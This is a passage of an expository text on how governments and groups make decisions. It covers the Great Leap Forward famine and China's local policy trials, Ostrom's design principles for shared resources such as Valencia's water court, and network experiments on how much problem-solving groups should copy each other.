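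They test this idea using decisions at two levels of government. The central government decided how much grain each province sent out or received, while provincial officials decided how much to return to hungry villages. As early as 1959, provinces returned more grain where the famine was worse. The central government did not systematically send less grain out of the worst-hit provinces until 1961. In 1959, it exported a net 4.16 million tonnes, the most in any year of the 1950s and 1960s, and in 1960 it still held 16.5 million tonnes in granaries.

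This evidence shows what central leaders did, but only indirectly what they knew. Leaders who knew about the deaths but cared more about industry might have acted the same way. Fan and colleagues think this unlikely because peasants were the party's main supporters and Mao eventually reversed the policy. But a few local officials did warn the leadership of shortages in 1959. The leaders told them to find their own solutions, and some months later the officials replied that they had the problem under control. It was also much safer for officials to report a flood than a harvest that had failed under Mao's own policies.

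Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, criticised the Leap at a party meeting at Lushan in July 1959, and Mao purged him. Meng and colleagues describe Peng as the only senior leader known to have raised the possibility of famine, but Fan and colleagues note that his letter to Mao attacked false reports without mentioning famine. If the leaders had listened, they could still have lowered the quotas for that autumn's harvest, before the winter and spring in which most of the victims died.

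The belief in record harvests was a dogma in the sense used here, because people could find evidence against it but the leadership had made that evidence dangerous to present. China's chief statistician advised provincial bureaus to report whatever pleased their leaders but to keep the true figures in case the centre later asked for them. Mao and Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, had to go around the official reports to learn what was happening. When Mao began to have doubts in late 1960, he asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Liu spent two months in his home province in early 1961.

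The government then quickly sent grain to the countryside, began importing food and moved workers back to farms. It kept the quota system but cut its share of the harvest from nearly 30% in 1960 to about 10% in 1965. The leaders could therefore abandon the policy once they accepted that it had failed, but the peasants could not leave their collectives, buy grain elsewhere or vote against the quotas.

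### Fear and ambition among officials

Officials had good reason to stay silent. In 1957, Mao had invited criticism of the party and then punished those who offered it. In this Anti-Rightist Campaign, the party branded nearly half a million people as enemies, and many of them lost their jobs or went to labour camps. Opposition to grain quotas was one of the main grounds for punishment.

He and Wu collected the number of purge victims in 1,389 counties from local histories and compared grain and death records before and during the Leap. An increase from 55 victims in a county to 226, the 25th to the 75th percentile, is associated with an 11-percentage-point rise in the chance that officials left farmers less than 165 kilograms of grain each, and with about 8% more deaths, or 28 per thousand people a year instead of 26. Officials in heavily purged counties also exaggerated harvests more often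 and by larger amounts. Two earlier campaigns of repression unrelated to grain policy provide a check on whether these counties were simply more violent.

The effect on deaths is modest for a famine in which death rates more than doubled. But the study compares counties, so it can only detect the effects of local differences in the purge. It cannot measure fear that spread across the whole country, since officials in counties with few victims could also read about the purge in the newspapers.

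Ambition may have mattered too. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with those led by alternate members, who had lower status and more to gain from promotion. It reported that alternates took about 3% more excess grain and that political rank explained 16.83% of the excess death rate. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) found a gap three times as large among officials ranked close to the line between the two grades.

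These numbers deserve little weight. The American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warns that the 2011 article may contain errors, including wrongly compiled indicators, that make its core findings unreliable. The original data are no longer available. Officials seeking promotion plausibly took more grain, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### Local trials since the late 1970s

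After the famine, some villages let individual households farm collective land, until Mao stopped it. The practice returned in late 1978, when farmers in Xiaogang, a village in Anhui province, secretly divided their land. Each household would deliver its share of the quota and keep the rest of its crop. Provincial leaders protected such trials, the central government permitted them in poor areas in 1980, and by the end of 1983 nearly all of rural China had adopted household farming. Foreign trade reform also began locally. In 1980, the government opened four special economic zones on the southern coast, where firms could operate under looser rules, and in 1984 it extended some of these freedoms to fourteen coastal cities.

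The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann describes the general process in *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008). A locality tries a new policy, either on its own initiative or at a ministry's request. If senior leaders like the results, they make the policy a model for other places, revise it as it spreads, and may turn it into national law. They can also stop the trial at any point. Heilmann calls this experimentation under hierarchy, because local officials propose and test methods but the centre keeps the right to choose among them.

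Local experiments help with Hayek's problem because central leaders do not need to know why household farming works in Anhui if they can see that it does. They also limit the damage from a bad idea, since a failed policy harms a few counties rather than the whole country. In Heilmann's account, experiments worked well where officials could benefit from new kinds of business. They largely failed to improve social services, where progress would have needed supervision by citizens and firm enforcement from the centre.

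The people's communes of the Great Leap Forward had also begun as a local trial, in Henan in the spring of 1958. Mao praised them that summer, and by the end of the year nearly all peasants belonged to one. Leaders extended the communes before they had a full year of results, and officials elsewhere had strong incentives to report success. Local trials protect against dogma only if they run long enough to reveal problems and people can report those problems safely.

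### What the experiments taught the centre

Shaoda Wang and David Yang examined this kind of learning in *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021), using government documents on more than 600 experiments since 1980. They found that over 80% took place in localities that were richer than average. Much of this bias arose because different levels of government had different incentives. The country would learn most from trials in typical places, but a politician whose career depends on a successful trial will prefer a place where it is likely to succeed.

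Local politicians also put more money and effort into the trials than other places could later match. Suppose a new rural insurance scheme costs 4 units per person and its benefits are worth 3 in an average county. In a rich county the benefits are worth 5, and extra staff raise them to 7. A trial there appears to show a gain of 3 per person. When the government extends the scheme nationwide without the extra staff, the average county loses 1 per person.

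Central officials could correct for this if they knew how unusual each site was and how much extra effort it had received. Wang and Yang found that the officials did not fully correct for it, which distorted the resulting national policies. The centre again received results that looked better than they were, but local officials no longer had to invent them because they could produce real successes that other counties could not repeat.

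A trial in a rich county can still be useful. If a policy fails there despite generous funding, it will probably fail elsewhere, so the central government can reject it without further trials. If it succeeds, it needs another test in typical counties, preferably chosen at random, with a budget that the whole country could afford. That test would be slower and would give ambitious politicians fewer chances to impress their superiors.

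### Other explanations for the difference

Much besides the way policy was made changed between the famine and the later growth. By the 1980s, China had better roads, more fertiliser, improved seeds and far more foreign trade. The government had also raised the prices it paid farmers, and its leaders remembered the famine. In the late 1950s, many villages had no telephone and a messenger could take weeks to reach them, so some of the delay in correcting the Leap would have occurred under any form of central planning.

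Death rates during the Great Leap Forward also varied widely by province. He and Wu report that they rose only modestly in Jiangxi and Shanxi, but by 30 per thousand in Anhui and Sichuan. All four provinces took part in the same national campaign, so the production target alone can't explain how many people died in each.

In the later period, counties tested different methods, but central leaders still set the main goals for all of them, above all economic growth, and decided which results counted as success. County leaders who chose cleaner air over growth could not expect to stay in office. In the terms used for the ten towns, the change affected information and some decision rights much more than goals. We can therefore learn little from this case about independent local authority, where a community can keep its own policy whatever the centre prefers. The government also continued to enforce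 some single targets. From about 1980 to 2015, while it experimented freely with trade and industry, it limited most families to one or two children, using fines, forced abortions and sterilisations.

The famine also took place under a dictatorship, which is different from a shared objective. England's flood agency also had one headline target, but auditors could publish their objections to it and keep their jobs. A dictator can also let each province choose its own policies, with no national target, as long as none of them threatens his power. In the Great Leap Forward, the output target and the punishment of critics reinforced each other, so we cannot tell from China's experience alone how much harm the target would have done if Peng Dehuai had been free to criticize it.

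## Local self-government of shared resources

China's counties could test a policy, but the central government decided whether it had worked and whether to keep it. In many fishing villages and farming districts, the people who share a resource make those decisions themselves. They write their own rules, choose who enforces them and change the ones that work badly. Higher authorities mainly help with disputes and with problems that cross local boundaries.

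### Many governments in one city

The study of polycentric government began with American suburbs. By the 1950s, many small municipalities and special districts surrounded the large cities. Critics called this a "crazy-quilt pattern" and wanted to replace it with a single metropolitan government, which some nicknamed Gargantua. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, replied that nobody should call the arrangement chaotic before studying how it worked. They argued that independent governments could act as a system if they competed, signed contracts with each other or took disputes to court. Whether they did was a question of fact, and the answer could differ from city to city.

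A town can also provide a service without producing it. After Lakewood became a city in 1954, Los Angeles County began selling a wide range of services to new cities like it. The county offered policing in standard units of one patrol car on continuous duty, with its support services. A city could buy these units, hire a private firm to sweep its streets, or do the work itself. It could stay small enough for residents to influence and still use a police force large enough to be efficient.

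Water was harder to divide. Los Angeles built its own aqueduct and required neighbouring towns to join the city to get the water. The towns resisted so strongly that later schemes needed their consent. A league of cities then negotiated a new water district, which brought water from the Colorado River. Where several suppliers pumped from the same underground basin, state courts settled their conflicting claims.

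In her Nobel lecture in economics, *Beyond Markets and States*, Elinor Ostrom (2009) describes how she and her colleagues tested the case for merging local governments. (Her husband, Vincent Ostrom, co-wrote the 1961 article.) In the 1970s, her team studied police services in 80 metropolitan areas. Two departments rarely provided the same service to the same residents, so there was little of the duplication reformers expected. Areas with many independent forces were more efficient at direct services such as patrols, while areas with only a few producers did better for radio communications and crime laboratories.

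These results suggest that the best size depends on the task. But they come from comparing existing cities, which may differ in other ways, and police output is hard to measure. According to the 1961 article, the number of arrests per 10,000 residents means little unless one knows the conditions in the community.

### Sharing water in Valencia

Elinor Ostrom is best known for her work on common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation water. It is hard to keep people from using these resources, and what one person takes is no longer available to others. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share an open pasture will inevitably ruin it. Many readers concluded that only government control or private ownership could save such resources. Ostrom's 1990 book *Governing the Commons* describes counterexamples in which users had managed shared resources themselves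 for generations.

Farmers on the dry plain around Valencia, in Spain, take water from the river Turia through a set of canals. In 1435, 84 farmers on two of the canals met in a monastery to agree on formal rules for who had a right to water, how to share it in good and bad years, and who would maintain the channels.

The right to water comes with the land. When the river is low, the farms along a canal take water in a fixed order. Each farmer may take as much as the crops need, without wasting any. A farmer who isn't ready when the water arrives has to wait for the next round. In a severe drought, canal officials give priority to the crops in greatest need.

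The farmers on each canal elect a fellow farmer, called the syndic, to run it, and guards patrol the channels. Much of the monitoring takes almost no extra effort, because the next farmer in line is waiting for the water and will notice if a neighbour takes too long. Farmers can also see whether the guards are doing their job.

Each canal has its own rules and officers, headed by a syndic. Every Thursday morning, the syndics meet as a water court outside the cathedral. They hear complaints without lawyers and decide them on the spot, using the rules of the canal concerned. The syndic of that canal takes no part in the judgment. The syndics also decide together when the river is low enough to require stricter rules.

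### Eight design principles

Ostrom first looked for specific rules that successful groups had in common. There were far too many, including 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could take, when and where. She settled instead on eight general features that long-lasting systems tended to have and failed ones lacked:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
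2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more also contribute more.
3. Most people affected by the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and they are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and increase for repeated or serious offences.
6. Users have a quick, cheap and local way to settle disputes.
7. The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules.
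8. If the resource is part of a larger system, its management has several layers, from the local group upwards.

Groups stay separate when they have boundaries and make their own rules, and when the government accepts their doing so. A boundary gives members a reason to limit their own use. Without one, if a village stops fishing its ground for a year, outsiders can take the fish and the villagers gain nothing. People who make rules locally can use the kind of knowledge Hayek thought planners would lack, such as which end of a canal silts up first.

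Dispute settlement and nested layers connect groups that would otherwise harm one another. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) gives the example of irrigation communities in northern New Mexico, which still share water under agreements they reached in court more than a century ago. Boundaries can also be flexible. In the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, herding groups have overlapping grazing areas and negotiate access as needed.

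### Tests of the principles

Cox and colleagues examined 91 studies published after Ostrom's book and scored each one's support for her principles from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. Nine purely theoretical studies averaged 2.33, so a large part of the criticism came from theory rather than fieldwork.

They also recorded which principles were present in 77 cases and whether each group had managed its resource successfully over the long term. The totals below differ because many cases lacked information on some of the principles.

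| Feature | Successful cases that had it | Failed cases that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Clear limits of the resource itself | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users help to change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Active monitors | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
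| Monitors who answer to users | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Graduated penalties | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Local dispute settlement | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Government accepts local rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Nested layers | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Accountable monitors and fair sharing of costs distinguish success from failure most clearly. The evidence for nested layers is the weakest. Cox and colleagues count 34 cases that fit this principle and 17 that don't, which is only slightly better than the 31 to 20 they would have counted if nested layers had been present in all 51 cases. Higher layers may matter a great deal where one group's use affects another's and very little elsewhere, but the table does not separate these situations.

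The review also led Cox and colleagues to distinguish monitoring users from monitoring the resource. This matters for dogma, because a village can enforce a fishing limit perfectly for years without noticing that the limit is too high. They cite a comparison of four American oyster fisheries, where the two that surveyed their stocks seemed more sustainable.

### Selection in the case studies

Researchers choose which places to write about, and a fishing community that broke up long ago may have left no rules to record. Ostrom's team had to screen more than 500 case studies to find usable information on 44 groups of fishers and 47 irrigation systems. A researcher who finds a healthy forest may also look harder for good rules to explain it. Cox and colleagues generally coded cases as the original researchers had described them, so any such bias would carry over into the table.

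Cause and effect can also be hard to tell apart. A study of 95 community-managed forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition. Its explanation was that villagers hire guards when their forest is already in trouble.

One response is to collect the same information at every site, whether or not it is doing well. Ostrom and her colleagues built a database of 229 irrigation systems in Nepal. Farmer-run systems tended to be in better repair, share water more equally and produce more rice than government-run ones. An earlier analysis had found the same pattern after allowing for environmental differences between sites. This is better evidence than a collection of success stories, although the government may have taken on harder sites in ways the data do not show.

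The results for forests less clearly favoured one type of owner. Among 163 forests in several countries, the 76 official government reserves were no denser on average than the other 87. In a separate analysis of 178 groups of forest users, groups that did more monitoring had denser forests.

Laboratory experiments avoid the selection problem because the researchers decide which rules each group plays under. In one series, eight students each divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared pool whose return per token fell as the group put more in. The group earned most when it put 36 tokens in the pool, but game theory predicted that self-interested players would put in 64. At 64 tokens, the pool provides only about 40% of the extra income available at 36.

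Players who could not communicate put in even more than 64. When players could talk face to face between rounds, they agreed on limits and often kept to them, although nobody could enforce the promises. Players who could fine one another without first discussing it overused the fines and lost much of what they had gained. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best, reaching 90% of the best possible result.

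Experiments with forest users in Colombia had similar results. People in five villages played a similar game and could discuss it. In five others, the researchers imposed the ideal limit on harvesting, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. Villagers under the imposed limit harvested more than those who could talk. An outside rule might have worked better with more inspections, or if villagers had discussed it first.

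In 2021, Tara Slough and colleagues published randomised trials of community monitoring in six countries, comparing 400 communities where they introduced it with 347 where they did not. Most of the 400 adopted it, and use of the shared resource fell modestly. The trials support only one of Ostrom's principles, monitoring, but they show that it can help even when outsiders introduce it. Running a similar trial of a water court that has taken centuries to develop would be much harder.

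### Local majorities and outsiders

In most of these studies, success means that the resource lasted and the group kept managing it. A forest could meet this standard because the larger landowners had shut out the poorest families. Ostrom's third principle requires only that most affected people can help change the rules, so a majority could still write them in its own favour. Cox and colleagues also report a concern that powerful residents or officials may take over village assemblies that are formally open.

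Boundaries also exclude people. At Chilika Lake in India, people from outside the traditional fishing communities began to compete for the catch in the 1990s. The dispute became violent, and in 1999 four people were shot. The national government stepped in to mediate, but this had not yet proved a workable way to settle the conflict.

A higher court can protect a minority only if it can overrule the local majority. Anyone who wants both local self-government and equal rights therefore has to decide which matters more when they conflict. Ostrom's principles don't settle this, because she drew them from what made institutions last rather than from a theory of justice.

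Being able to leave also protects members of a group. A suburban resident who dislikes the local council can move to the next town, and people in communities formed by free choice could also leave. A farmer would find it much harder to leave inherited land. But easier exit can also weaken the group. A study of 48 irrigation communities in south India found less cooperation where links to towns and markets were stronger. A likely reason is that people with other income depend less on the canal and have less reason to maintain it. This makes even local arrangements that have lasted for centuries fragile when the surrounding economy changes.

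### Spillovers, vetoes and delay

Vincent Ostrom and colleagues recognised that independent towns have little reason to deal with pollution that drifts across their boundaries. A town that acts alone pays the full cost but shares the benefit with its neighbours, and each town can excuse its own inaction by pointing to the others. Pasadena, for example, suffered badly from smog but was too small to control it. California created county districts to control air pollution, and when these also proved too small, the state took on more of the work.

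Joint action can also fail because too many people can block it. If ten towns must all approve a shared flood barrier, and each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the barrier has only about a 35% chance of approval. A majority vote would make approval much more likely, but it would let some towns impose costs on others. Courts can divide an existing water supply without any town giving up its independence, but they work case by case and cannot increase the supply. The cities of southern California needed a new joint body to get more water.

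Duplication seems less serious, at least in policing. Some of it can be useful, because two towns that run the same service can compare their costs.

### Climate policy as the hard case

The atmosphere is a common-pool resource that everyone uses. In papers published in 2009 and 2010, Elinor Ostrom argued that people should not wait for a global treaty before cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Cities, firms and households can act sooner, and many of their measures also bring local benefits, such as lower fuel bills and cleaner air. Different places can try different methods and copy those that work. She did not claim that this would make international agreements unnecessary, and she acknowledged that local efforts could suffer from free-riding and inconsistent rules, or move emissions elsewhere.

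Ostrom's critics reply that local benefits are too small to justify most of the cuts the world needs. Suppose cutting a tonne of emissions prevents £100 of climate damage worldwide, including 10p in the city that makes the cut. If the cut also gives the city's residents £30 worth of cleaner air, it is worth £30.10 to them and £130 to the world as a whole. Ostrom is right that local benefits make a large difference, since without the cleaner air the city would pay at most 10p. But a city that considers only its own residents will still reject every cut that costs between £30.10 and £130, even though the world as a whole would gain from it.

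It is also unclear whether her principles apply at this scale. Cox and colleagues report doubts from several researchers, including Oran Young and Fikret Berkes, but could not test this because all their cases were local. Nobody can fence off the atmosphere, its billions of users cannot meet to agree on limits, and no world court can fine a large country that refuses to pay. Dispute settlement and fair sharing of costs still seem relevant to negotiations between governments. Local action is therefore a good way to start cutting emissions and discover cheaper methods, but the remaining cuts depend on an agreement that gives people in each place a reason to consider the damage their emissions cause elsewhere.

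### A simulation of central planning

A computer simulation could in principle compare central and polycentric decisions under the same conditions. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) examines a program that creates imaginary economies with 150 industries and ten regions. In one version, a planner estimates demand and sets production targets. In two others, 140 firms respond to changing prices, and one of these two, called the "meta-market", has stronger protection against shortages. A scoring formula combines eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality and pollution.

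| System | Average loss in ten initial economies | Average loss in five further economies |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.102 | 0.110 |
| Market | 0.307 | 0.313 |
| Meta-market | 0.268 | 0.270 |

The planner also won in every one of another 100 economies, but much of its lead comes from the program's design. The program assigns firms to industries at random, which left 61 of the 150 industries without a firm in a typical economy, and no new firm can enter. The planner sets a target for every industry and gives priority to essential goods, which the scoring formula rewards. It also has direct access to data on production methods and capacity, and the program sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero. Fernández Salguero acknowledges that running more economies from the same program cannot correct for any of this.

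Despite the title, the simulated planner is centralised, and Fernández Salguero writes that the model does not test polycentric planning in Ostrom's sense. The planner uses an average of local information, but the regions make no decisions, hold no budgets and cannot negotiate or appeal against their targets. He suggests a new version in which regional and industrial planners would have these powers and a central body would coordinate them. That version would need to measure the harm from duplicated work, veto points, inconsistent standards and slow coordination, as well as any benefit from better local knowledge.

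## How much problem-solving groups should copy each other

Elinor Ostrom hoped that cities cutting their emissions would try different methods and copy the ones that worked. That leaves open how quickly they should copy. A city that adopts its neighbour's scheme straight away gets an immediate benefit, but it gives up its own unfinished scheme, which might have turned out better.

Researchers have studied this question with computer simulations and groups of volunteers. Members of each group share a goal and are scored the same way, and the groups differ mainly in who can see whose solutions, and when. The studies therefore show the effects of sharing information, not of having different values. Even if groups do better when they work apart for a while, they could still all serve one objective.

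### Problems with many peaks

Suppose the ten towns agree on one score for flood protection. Each town decides whether to dig a storage pond, whether to widen its river channel, and whether to install pumps. These choices interact because a wider channel brings water faster than a town without pumps can handle, and a pond interferes with the pumps.

| What the town builds | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
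| Pond | 6 |
| Wider channel | 1 |
| Pumps | 4 |
| Pond and wider channel | 4 |
| Pond and pumps | 3 |
| Wider channel and pumps | 9 |
| All three | 2 |

If a town changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements, it can get stuck. A town with just a pond scores 6, and any single change would lower its score, so it stays there. To reach 9, it would have to fill in the pond, widen the channel and buy pumps.

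Researchers picture such a problem as a landscape in which height is a solution's score. A rugged problem has many peaks, which are solutions that no small change improves, and most are lower than the highest. A smooth problem has one peak, so anyone who keeps climbing will reach it.

Copying can move a town from one peak to a higher one, but it can also stop a town from finding the highest. A town with only pumps scores 4 and is one change away from 9. If it sees a neighbour scoring 6 with a pond, it copies the pond and gets stuck at 6. If it can't see the neighbour, it keeps trying changes. Only one of its three possible changes improves its score, but if it picks one at random each year and news of the pond takes five years to arrive, it has four tries first. That gives it an 80% chance of finding the best solution, which the other towns can then copy.

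### Lazer and Friedman's simulation

*The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* (Lazer and Friedman, 2005; full version 2007) simulated this process on a larger scale. Each problem has 20 yes-or-no choices, so there are 1,048,576 possible solutions. The value of each choice depends on five others, and the computer draws these values at random. This is an NK model, where N is the number of choices (20) and K is the number of others that affect each one (5). If K is zero, the problem is smooth.

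The simulation has 100 agents, each starting with a random solution. At every step, an agent does the following:

1. It looks at the solutions of the agents it is linked to.
2. If any of them scores higher than its own, it copies the best one.
3. If none does, it changes one of its own 20 choices at random and keeps the change if its score rises.

Lazer and Friedman ran this simulation on 1,000 problems and compared different networks. In the fully connected network, every agent sees all the others, which takes 4,950 links for 100 agents. In the sparsest network, the agents form a line and see only their immediate neighbors, which takes 99 links.

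The fully connected group improves quickly. At the first step, everyone copies the leader. Each of the 100 agents then tries a random change to that same solution. Together they test nearly all of the 20 possible changes, and they all move to the best result. Before long, every agent is on the same peak, where no single change helps, and the rules don't allow them to leave it.

In the line network, a good solution spreads by only one link per step, so distant agents keep improving different solutions. After 16 steps, the line still holds about 13 different solutions. Its average score is lower than the fully connected group's at first but higher by the end. Lazer and Friedman found a similar trade-off when they varied how often agents look at one another's solutions. Groups that looked more often did better early and worse later.

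Networks with too few links also did badly. Some of the random networks split into separate components, a simple form of fragmentation. The agents in each component settled on the best solution found there and could not learn of a better one elsewhere. Sparse links also lose their advantage on smooth problems, because every agent eventually reaches the same peak and a fully connected group gets there sooner.

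The agents in this model always copy a better solution and never accept a temporary loss to pursue an idea. People can do otherwise, so it isn't obvious that human groups would get stuck in the same way.

### Scientists who agree too soon

Lazer and Friedman's agents know exactly how good each solution is, but scientists have to estimate this from data. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled scientists doing this in papers published in 2007 and 2010. In his model, each scientist uses whichever of two treatments she thinks is better, then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of her contacts. If everyone gives up on a treatment, nobody collects more data on it, so a wrong decision can last forever. Futarchy has a similar weakness, because bets on a policy that never passes are always cancelled.

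Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients. Three doctors know that a new one cures either 60% or 40%. It actually cures 60%. All three think it is probably better, so each gives it to ten patients. The results are slightly unlucky.

| Doctor | Initial belief that the new treatment is better | Patients cured | Belief if all three share results | Belief if they form a line, A–B–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
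| A | 55% | 3 of 10 | 35% | 19% |
| B | 60% | 5 of 10 | 40% | 40% |
| C | 65% | 6 of 10 | 45% | 81% |

With full sharing, every doctor's belief falls below 50%, so they all return to the old treatment and never find out they were wrong. In the line, doctor C doesn't see A's bad results and keeps using the new treatment. B sees C's results and may change her mind again. With these starting beliefs, the chance that all three give up on the new treatment after the first round is about 10% with full sharing and about 4% in the line.

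In Zollman's simulations, less connected groups were more likely to settle on the better treatment, but they took longer. He argued that a scientific community needs temporary diversity, with some members testing each option until the evidence is good enough to choose. Having few links between scientists can preserve this diversity, and so can very strong initial opinions. But if a group has both, its members may keep disagreeing long after the evidence should have resolved the question.

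Zollman's main historical example is the peptic ulcer. Researchers had suspected both bacteria and stomach acid as causes. In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer reported that stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients showed no sign of bacteria living there. Most researchers then abandoned the bacterial explanation. In the early 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, which turned out to cause most ulcers. They won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

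On Zollman's account, one influential study led to premature consensus. If fewer researchers had heard of it, some might have kept looking for bacteria. This is plausible, but one case is weak evidence about networks. Palmer's stain showed these bacteria poorly, so a better stain might also have prevented the mistake.

In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested how much Zollman's result depends on the numbers in his model. They found that fewer links help only in a narrow range of hard problems, where there are few scientists, each collects little data and the treatments differ only slightly. For example, if each of the three doctors treated 100 patients instead of ten, the chance that they would all give up after sharing their results would be well under one in a thousand. Larger studies, where possible, seem a better remedy than keeping scientists apart. Limiting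 contact may still be worth considering for diseases too rare for large studies.

### Experiments with people

An early experiment with people gave results similar to Lazer and Friedman's. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (2008), Mason, Jones and Goldstone asked people to guess numbers and showed them their neighbours' guesses and scores. When the scores had a single peak, groups found it fastest if everyone saw everyone else's guesses and scores. When there were also good but lower peaks, groups found the highest one fastest in a small-world network, where most links are local and a few are shortcuts.

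*Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012), a larger study, found evidence for the opposite. It ran 256 online experiments with groups of 16. Over 15 rounds, players chose locations on a desert map to search for hidden oil. Each player could see where three others had searched and what they had earned. The networks differed in the average number of steps between players. Groups did better than people working alone, as Mason and Watts had expected. But groups with short paths, in which information spreads quickly, did better than groups with long paths, even though the map had many lower peaks in earnings that could draw players away from the highest one.

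*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) then tested Lazer and Friedman's theory on 180 people with training in statistics. Participants chose which variables to include in a predictive model. One problem, predicting a company's weekly sales, had 14 variables and therefore 16,384 possible models. The problems were rugged because a model's accuracy could depend on how its variables interacted.

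Brackbill and Centola ran eight trials, each with a different problem. In each trial, two groups worked on the same problem from the same starting solutions. Seven trials used groups of ten and one used groups of twenty. In the well-connected group, everyone was linked to everyone else and saw the four best solutions. In the other, people saw only the solutions of their four nearest neighbours. In each of 15 rounds, a participant could copy a solution, add one variable, or remove one variable.

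| Result | Everyone linked | Four neighbours each |
|---|---|---|
| Average solution after the first round | 69% better than the other group's | |
| Best solution at the end | | Better in all eight trials, by 20% on average |
| Trials in which the group found the best possible solution | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Different solutions tried | | 36% more than the other group |

If the network made no difference, the chance of one type of group winning all eight trials would be about 1 in 128. Both types of group spent the same share of their turns exploring. But in the fully linked groups, 64% of participants copied the best available solution in the first round, so most of them then explored around the same point. By the end, an average of 84% of people in the sparser groups had a better solution than anyone in the matching fully linked group.

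Such a small delay made a surprisingly large difference. If the ten people sat in a ring and each saw two neighbours on either side, a solution could reach everyone in three rounds. The result may partly reflect the rules of the contest, because the system automatically put participants back on their old model if they tried one that scored worse. A real analyst can keep working on a worse model because she thinks it has promise. Brackbill and Centola report that their simulations gave similar results when agents sometimes moved to worse solutions at random, but random moves are a poor substitute for an analyst's judgment about which models are promising.

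### Why the results conflict

Centola, one of the two people who ran the data-science contest, argues in his review *The network science of collective intelligence* (2022) that Mason and Watts's results neither clearly support nor clearly contradict Lazer and Friedman's theory. He argues that paid online volunteers are a poor match for professionals under competitive pressure. He also says the players could see how popular each solution was in the whole group, which may have led them to copy the majority instead of the best performer.

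These objections are not very convincing. Centola's own participants included students and could win at most $10. Mason and Watts showed each player the searches of only three others, so the popularity a player saw was local. They also found a clear advantage for well-connected groups. But Centola is right that how people choose what to copy matters.

*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) simulated 100 agents working on problems with 15 yes-or-no choices. In some groups, each agent looked at the solution of the best performer among three contacts. In others, each agent looked at the most common solution among the three. Agents copied that solution only if it scored higher than their own, and otherwise tried one change to their own.

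The flood table helps explain the difference. Suppose a town with pumps looks at three others, two with pumps and one with a pond. If it copies the best, it takes the pond and gets stuck at 6. If it follows the majority, it already has pumps, so it tries a change of its own and may reach 9.

On rugged problems, sparse networks did better than dense ones when agents copied the best solution among their contacts, but dense networks did better when agents followed the majority. In every network, following the majority of three contacts gave better final results than copying the best. Checking nine contacts was worse than checking three, because the larger sample made it easier to settle on a good solution too early. According to *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a group does best when either its network or its copying rule encourages exploration and the other spreads what members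 find.

This could explain why Mason and Watts disagree with Lazer and Friedman. Mason and Watts's players were much more likely to copy a solution if at least two of their three contacts had it. But Barkoczi and Galesic don't know exactly which rules the players followed, and people in real groups probably follow different rules from one another.

The tasks also differed in how freely people could explore on their own. In the data-science contest, participants could change only one variable at a time unless they copied someone. In the oil game, they could jump anywhere on the map, so copying a mediocre location did not trap them there. Players in the better-connected groups explored more than the others, the opposite of what Lazer and Friedman's model would predict.

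Time and payment also matter. Both experiments lasted 15 rounds, but Mason and Watts paid players for the points they collected along the way. This rewards a group for finding oil early, when fast communication helps most. Their map also had one main peak and many smaller ones, so once someone found the main peak's slope, the others needed to hear about it quickly. In the data-science contest, the best model depended on how well a large set of variables worked together, so having people try different combinations was more valuable.

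Group members can also use their links to collaborate, not just to copy. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) simulated 16 agents on a map like the one in the oil game. Each agent has one of 100 skills, and each square on the map matches one of them. Agents can see the squares next to them, plus squares up to six units away that match their skill. When an agent collaborates, it also sees nearby squares that match its contacts' skills, much like asking a colleague, "What would you try next if you were in my place?"

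The line did better than the fully connected network when agents mostly copied, but worse when they mostly collaborated. Part of the reason is that a collaborating agent can see about 24 squares in the fully connected network, compared with about 12 in the line and about 10 when working alone. In the main model, there is no penalty for collaborating, however many colleagues an agent consults. Akçakır and colleagues found that dense networks and frequent collaboration were less valuable when each agent could consult only a limited number of contacts at a time.

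They also found that copying on the rugged map left groups with worse top solutions than the same number of agents working alone. But copying raised the average, because members who were doing badly could catch up. A design team that needs one good answer may therefore want less copying than a sales force in which everyone's result counts. Groups that collaborated first and copied later got both a good top solution and a high average. In a fully connected group, one round of copying at the end brought everyone up to the best member's level.

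Researchers have only recently begun to run such tests with groups of language models. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) notes that earlier studies of these groups did not vary the communication network on tasks of this kind. It also reports that behaviour differs greatly between generations of models, so it uses a single fixed model. A result from one model may therefore not hold for its successor.

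### Sharing facts and sharing theories

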